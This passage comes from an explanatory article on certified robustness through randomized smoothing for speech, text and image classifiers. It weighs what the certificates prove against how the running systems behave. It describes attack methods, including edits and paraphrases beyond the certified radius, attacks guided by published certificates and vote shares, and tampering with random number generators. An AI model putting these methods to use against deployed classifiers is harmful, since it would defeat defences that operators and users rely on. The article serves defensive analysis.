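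Shamsaie and Modarressi allow Σ to be taken from the codebook region of the clean input or set to a single covariance for all inputs. Only the single covariance protects a working system, because a system under attack never receives the clean input. If it took Σ from the altered input, it might use a different covariance from the one in the proof. The same problem arises when self-denoising picks a masking rate for each text.

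### The proved floor and the measured results

With σ = 0.25, PALS-Certify certified 47.0% of decisions at a latent radius of 0.5. The largest possible radius was 0.616, a limit again set by the number of sampled copies, here 1,000.

The paper describes the 0.5 as an ordinary distance, the same in every direction. This would be correct only if the noise variance in the weakest direction were at least 66% of the average, but Shamsaie and Modarressi call the latent geometry "strongly anisotropic", meaning very uneven. The 0.5 is therefore more likely to be the radius of the ellipsoid, which covers smaller changes in some directions. If so, the reported advantage of up to 10 percentage points over round noise comes from comparing regions of different shapes.

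An attacker changes the waveform, not the latent vectors, so the latent radius must be converted into a waveform radius. Shamsaie and Modarressi measured how much the encoder magnifies small changes on 10,000 five-second segments and used the 95th percentile, a factor of 3.7. Dividing by this factor turns a latent radius of 0.616 into a waveform norm of about 0.17. They call the conversion heuristic because one segment in twenty had a larger factor and an attacker would look for the changes that the encoder magnifies most. Adding the noise to the waveform instead would make the conversion unnecessary.

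Even with this conversion, the certificate covers perturbations only up to about −26 dB, a twentieth of the amplitude allowed at 0 dB. The weakest attacks tested, at −20 dB, had twice the certified amplitude. PALS-Train kept the hijack rate below 9% at every budget from −20 to 0 dB. Shamsaie and Modarressi describe the certificate as a guaranteed minimum that this measured robustness far exceeds.

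But the floor and the measurements come from different systems. PALS-Train adds no noise at inference and takes no vote, so it has no certificate at any radius, and the 8.3% hijack rate is only an experimental result. PALS-Certify has the certificate, but it needs 1,000 noisy runs per decision, which is a lot for a model meant to answer in less than a second.

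## Whether a certificate makes a system secure

A certificate proves that a smoothed classifier's answer stays the same within a stated distance of one input. A secure system must give correct answers even when someone is trying to cause wrong ones, and a certificate shows that it does only if four assumptions hold. Attackers must stay within the certified distance, and the correct answer must be the same for every input within that distance. The certificate must still be informative if an attacker altered the input before the system received it. The running system must also follow the procedure that the proof describes.

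Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, argue that current methods leave critical gaps. Practitioners cannot tell from a certificate whether an input has been altered, and they lack clear criteria for judging certification schemes. Cullen and colleagues also warn that the word "guaranteed" can create a security risk by leading users to expect too much.

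Mangal, Leino and colleagues had published a full defence of certificates two years earlier, in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023). They accept that few production systems use certified defences but consider the research practically worthwhile. The mathematical results in the two papers are compatible, and the dispute is mostly about how much a proof is worth when its assumptions may fail.

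### Attacks outside the certified distance

An attacker has no reason to stay within a certified radius. The sentence "The film was a waste of an evening" can become "I wish I had stayed at home", which expresses much the same opinion but shares no words with the original. This change takes eight word edits, but CERT-ED can certify at most six when it deletes 90% of the words. An attacker can also have a language model paraphrase a whole message. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may choose to make many edits.

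An attack on audio can leave the certified region even if it changes each value only slightly, because small changes to thousands of values add up to a large norm. This difference between a limit on each value and a limit on the norm can also mislead people who test a defence. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares attacks that may change each feature by a set amount with certificates whose ℓ2 radius is the same number. With 100 features, changing all of them by that amount gives a norm ten times the certified radius. Measured robustness exceeded certified accuracy in every test, but the paper calls this a consistency check, not a proof that the certificate covers the attacks. The two percentages also have different denominators, because measured robustness excludes inputs that the model misclassified before the attack.

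Mangal and colleagues reply that resistance to small changes is a minimum requirement, because a system that fails on changes too small for people to notice is unsafe whatever else it can withstand. They add that the mathematics can also apply to other kinds of change. For example, researchers can describe each rotation of a photograph by its angle and certify a range of angles, even though the rotated versions do not form a ball around the original. Edit-distance certificates likewise replaced the norm with a measure suited to text. Paraphrase is harder to certify because no single number like an angle describes how far a sentence has been reworded.

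### Close texts with opposite meanings

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020), experts edited texts slightly so that the correct label changed. One 35-word film review describes a viewer who was "extremely tolerant" and felt "quite sick" by the end. Changing "tolerant" to "amused" and "sick" to "happy" turns the review from negative to positive.

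CERT-ED's median radius on film reviews is also two words when it deletes 90% of the words. If the original review had that radius, the classifier would provably mislabel the happy version as negative. A classifier that labels both versions correctly can certify at most one edit on one of them and none on the other, because if it certified one edit on both, the text with only one of the two words changed would need both labels.

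How often this happens depends on the task. Huang and colleagues point out that a text's sentiment may depend on a single adjective, whereas fake-news detection typically relies on features spread over the whole text. Six edits seldom change what kind of writing a 270-word article is, but even one can change whether it is true, such as deleting "not" from "the minister was not charged". The certificate therefore suits a filter that recognises the style of unreliable news better than one meant to check facts. In *AdaptDel*, Huang and colleagues call edit distance "still a syntactic surrogate" for similarity of meaning.

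A synonym table avoids some of these cases, but replacing a word with a listed synonym can still change what a text means to a human reader, contrary to what Ye and colleagues expect of SAFER's table. For example, "race" and "competition" are synonyms in some sentences but not in "the whole race of human kind". Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) give this example in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, where they also tested whether training on synonyms makes a model ignore changes that matter.

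They used SAFER's random synonyms to train models that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One attack swapped in synonyms and succeeded if the model changed its answer. The other replaced a single word with its opposite and succeeded if the model kept its answer. The table gives the success rates:

| Training | BERT: synonyms | BERT: opposites | RoBERTa: synonyms | RoBERTa: opposites |
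|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37% | 57% | 31% | 56% |
| SAFER | 11% | 63% | 10% | 67% |
| Balanced | 26% | 34% | 28% | 33% |

SAFER's training made the models more robust to replacing words with synonyms but less sensitive to replacing them with opposites. The balanced method trains the model to represent a text as similar to versions with synonyms and different from versions with opposites. It lost some of the protection against synonyms and hardly affected accuracy on unaltered texts. The figures for opposites are approximate because replacing a word with its opposite does not always change the right answer.

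The same problem can undermine a formal certificate. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, examined a classifier of handwritten digits with a certified accuracy of 87%. The certificate, which did not come from smoothing, allowed each pixel to change by up to 40% of the range from black to white. The researchers altered digits within that limit so that people would read them as different ones. The classifier agreed with people on 60% of the digits that a program had altered and on 12% of those altered by hand. The proof was correct, but the changes it covered included some that turned one digit into another, for which the classifier should have changed its answer.

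A better measure of distance would solve this, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfect one is as hard as the classification task itself. A perfect measure would always place an input closer to others with the same correct label than to any with a different label. It could therefore be used to classify a new input by comparing it with one labelled example of each class and choosing the label of the nearest one.

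Mangal and colleagues agree that nobody can formally specify similarity of meaning. If a second model judged the similarity, an attacker could try to fool both models at once. They conclude that researchers should keep using simple distances, because these at least permit proofs. For text, that is a good argument for small radii on tasks where a few words rarely decide the answer, but not for making the radius as large as possible. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes the extreme case, a classifier that returns the same label for every input, as trivially robust. On a collection with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, its certified accuracy would be 50% at every radius.

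### Certificates on altered inputs

A deployed system computes the certificate around the input it receives, which an attacker may already have altered. If the attacker has changed a spam message so that the filter labels it harmless, the filter may also issue a certificate for that wrong label.

Mangal and colleagues prove that such a certificate can still be useful, for the same reason as with altered recordings. If the filter labels a message harmless with a radius of three edits, and the attacker made at most three, the filter would also have labelled the original harmless. The attack then didn't change the label, though the label may be wrong. If the attacker made four edits, the certificate doesn't cover the original. An operator can therefore use certificates to detect tampering only by assuming a limit on its extent.

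Attackers can exploit this limit. In *Breaking certified defenses* (2020), a large but visually subtle change made a smoothed classifier mislabel a photograph and certify the wrong label with a radius of 0.24. The original photograph had a radius of 0.13. Because the two labels differ, the certified regions cannot overlap, so the change must have had a norm of at least 0.37. According to the paper, the attack does not invalidate either certificate. But the example shows that a large radius is not evidence of a correct label. A user who treated the radius as a confidence score would have trusted the altered photograph more than the original.

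Published certificates can also help an attacker search for a change that fools the system. The attack in *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses them in two stages. While the label is still correct, no change within the certified radius can succeed, so the attacker steps beyond it. Once the label has changed, the altered image has its own certified radius, so the attacker can move almost that far back towards the original and keep the wrong label. This makes the change harder to notice.

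On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, this attack succeeded on 91% of images at σ = 0.5, with a median change of 0.83. Ordinary projected gradient descent succeeded on 92%, with a median change of 0.92, but took four times as long. On ImageNet, the new attack's median change was 1.14, compared with 2.05 for projected gradient descent, but it succeeded on only 63% of images, compared with 82%. The medians cover only successful attacks, so the new attack's lower median on ImageNet may partly reflect easier images.

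The researchers recommend keeping both the certificates and the vote shares secret and releasing only the label. Hiding only the radius isn't enough, because anyone who knows the vote shares and σ can recompute it. The attack still outperformed the others when σ was only an estimate. An attacker could also build a substitute model and attack that, though this would take more effort. All of these tests used images. For text, the case for hiding the vote shares is at least as strong, because the direct attacks on CERT-ED and RanMASK already used them to choose which words to change.

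If operators follow this advice, a user who receives only the label cannot tell which answers carry a certificate, and researchers outside the company cannot check the radii. One compromise is to publish certified accuracy on a test collection and keep the certificates for individual inputs inside the system, where the operator can use them to choose which inputs a person reviews.

### What the running system does

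Smoothing needs thousands of randomized copies of an input to certify an answer, but many systems would use far fewer to produce one. Using fewer copies matters most near the edge of the certified radius, where an attacker can bring the vote close to a tie. With two labels, a system that takes the majority vote of 100 copies and never abstains would then be wrong almost half the time.

Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a safety margin as well. To keep the winning label's share above 60% after the attack, the radius becomes

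R = σ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(0.6))

With pA = 0.99, this lowers the radius from 2.33σ to 2.07σ. A majority vote over 100 copies would then be right at least 97% of the time for any input within the radius. The smaller radius better describes the system in use, although an operator still needs the large batch of copies to establish pA.

Mangal and colleagues argue that sampling requires too much computation to certify inputs as they arrive. They prefer networks trained so that their scores cannot change faster than a known limit, called a Lipschitz bound. Dividing the top score's lead by this limit gives a radius without sampling. But they concede that standard attention, a central component of transformers, has no such bound. The language models and many of the speech systems in use today would therefore need a different design to use this approach.

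The noise must also be random. Programs usually produce it with a pseudorandom generator, which computes the same sequence of numbers whenever it starts from the same value, called a seed. If a system reused one seed for every input, an attacker who learned it could search for a text that fools the resulting noisy copies, and the stated confidence would no longer apply. Fresh noise for each input prevents this, but repeated attempts still carry a risk. CERT-ED's experiments used a 5% risk of error for each text, so at worst one attempt in twenty could receive a radius that is too large.

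An attacker can make certificates wrong more directly by tampering with the random number generator. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, first replaced the Gaussian noise with noise from another distribution, which distorted the certificates but was fairly easy to detect. They then altered the default generator of NumPy, a widely used numerical library, by changing one bit in every 64. This overstated or understated robustness by a factor of up to 81, and the altered generator still passed the randomness tests recommended by NIST, the US standards institute. The attack requires access to the operator's software, which would allow other damage too, but it is hard to notice because the model and its ordinary answers need not change. Dahiya and colleagues attacked Gaussian noise, but random masking and deletion depend on the same kind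 of generator.

The smoothing theorem assumes exact real numbers, but computers round them, which can make a certificate false. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2022) constructs a simple classifier for which this happens and proposes a procedure that prevents it. Rounding can also invalidate certificates that don't use smoothing. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) found label-changing inputs inside the certified radii of linear classifiers and verified neural networks. Waveform smoothing needs the corrected smoothing procedure for its guarantee to hold strictly. Masking or deleting whole words avoids rounding noisy inputs, because the noise adds no numbers to the text.

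Operators may also choose settings that certify very little. In *Randomized Smoothing under Attack*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) attacked smoothed image classifiers using only the models' outputs. The settings that stopped these attacks while preserving accuracy were very different from those that gave high certified robustness. Similarly, RanMASK with light masking scored well under attack but could not certify robustness to even one changed word. An operator who tunes a system against known attacks should therefore recompute the certificates at the final settings instead of quoting them from a paper.

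### What certificates still offer

When its assumptions hold, a certificate guarantees a minimum expected accuracy against every attack within its limits, which no attack test can do. Suppose a spam filter has a certified accuracy of 80% at three edits, and no three edits turn spam into a harmless message or the reverse. Mangal and colleagues prove that no attacker limited to three edits can then push the filter's expected accuracy below 80%. An estimate of this minimum from a finite test collection has a sampling error, but a cleverer attack cannot lower the minimum itself. Accuracy measured in an attack test can fall when the attack is stronger. The learned speech denoiser, for example, looked much weaker once researchers let the same attack run for longer.

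The proof covers future messages only if they resemble the test collection. It also requires texts with different correct labels to be far enough apart. Mangal and colleagues say standard datasets meet this condition, but the edited film review breaks it at a radius of two edits, so the floor is more reliable for spam than for sentiment.

Certificates can make defences easier to compare, because the result does not depend on who designed the attack or how long it ran. The certificates must still cover the same kind of change and be summarised with a sensible metric. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, reached the best average radius on CIFAR-10 without training for robustness on the full range of data. This is possible because, under the Gaussian formula, the radius grows steeply as the vote nears unanimity. Raising the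 winning share from 99% to 99.9% on an easy input adds 0.76σ to its radius, while raising it from 50% to 70% on a hard input adds only 0.52σ. Sun and colleagues recommend reporting how the vote shares are distributed over the test inputs. CluCERT's comparison of text defences relied on average radii, but certified accuracy at each number of edits would be more informative.

Models trained on noise also tend to withstand changes well beyond the proved radius. Even the attack in *Et Tu Certifications*, which used the certificates, typically needed changes 56% larger than the certified radius on CIFAR-10 and 127% larger on ImageNet, at σ = 0.5. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) tries to prove more of this robustness by assuming a limit on how fast the base classifier's output can change with its input. That could enlarge the radius, but the operator would have to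 establish the limit for the actual network, which the original theorem does not require.
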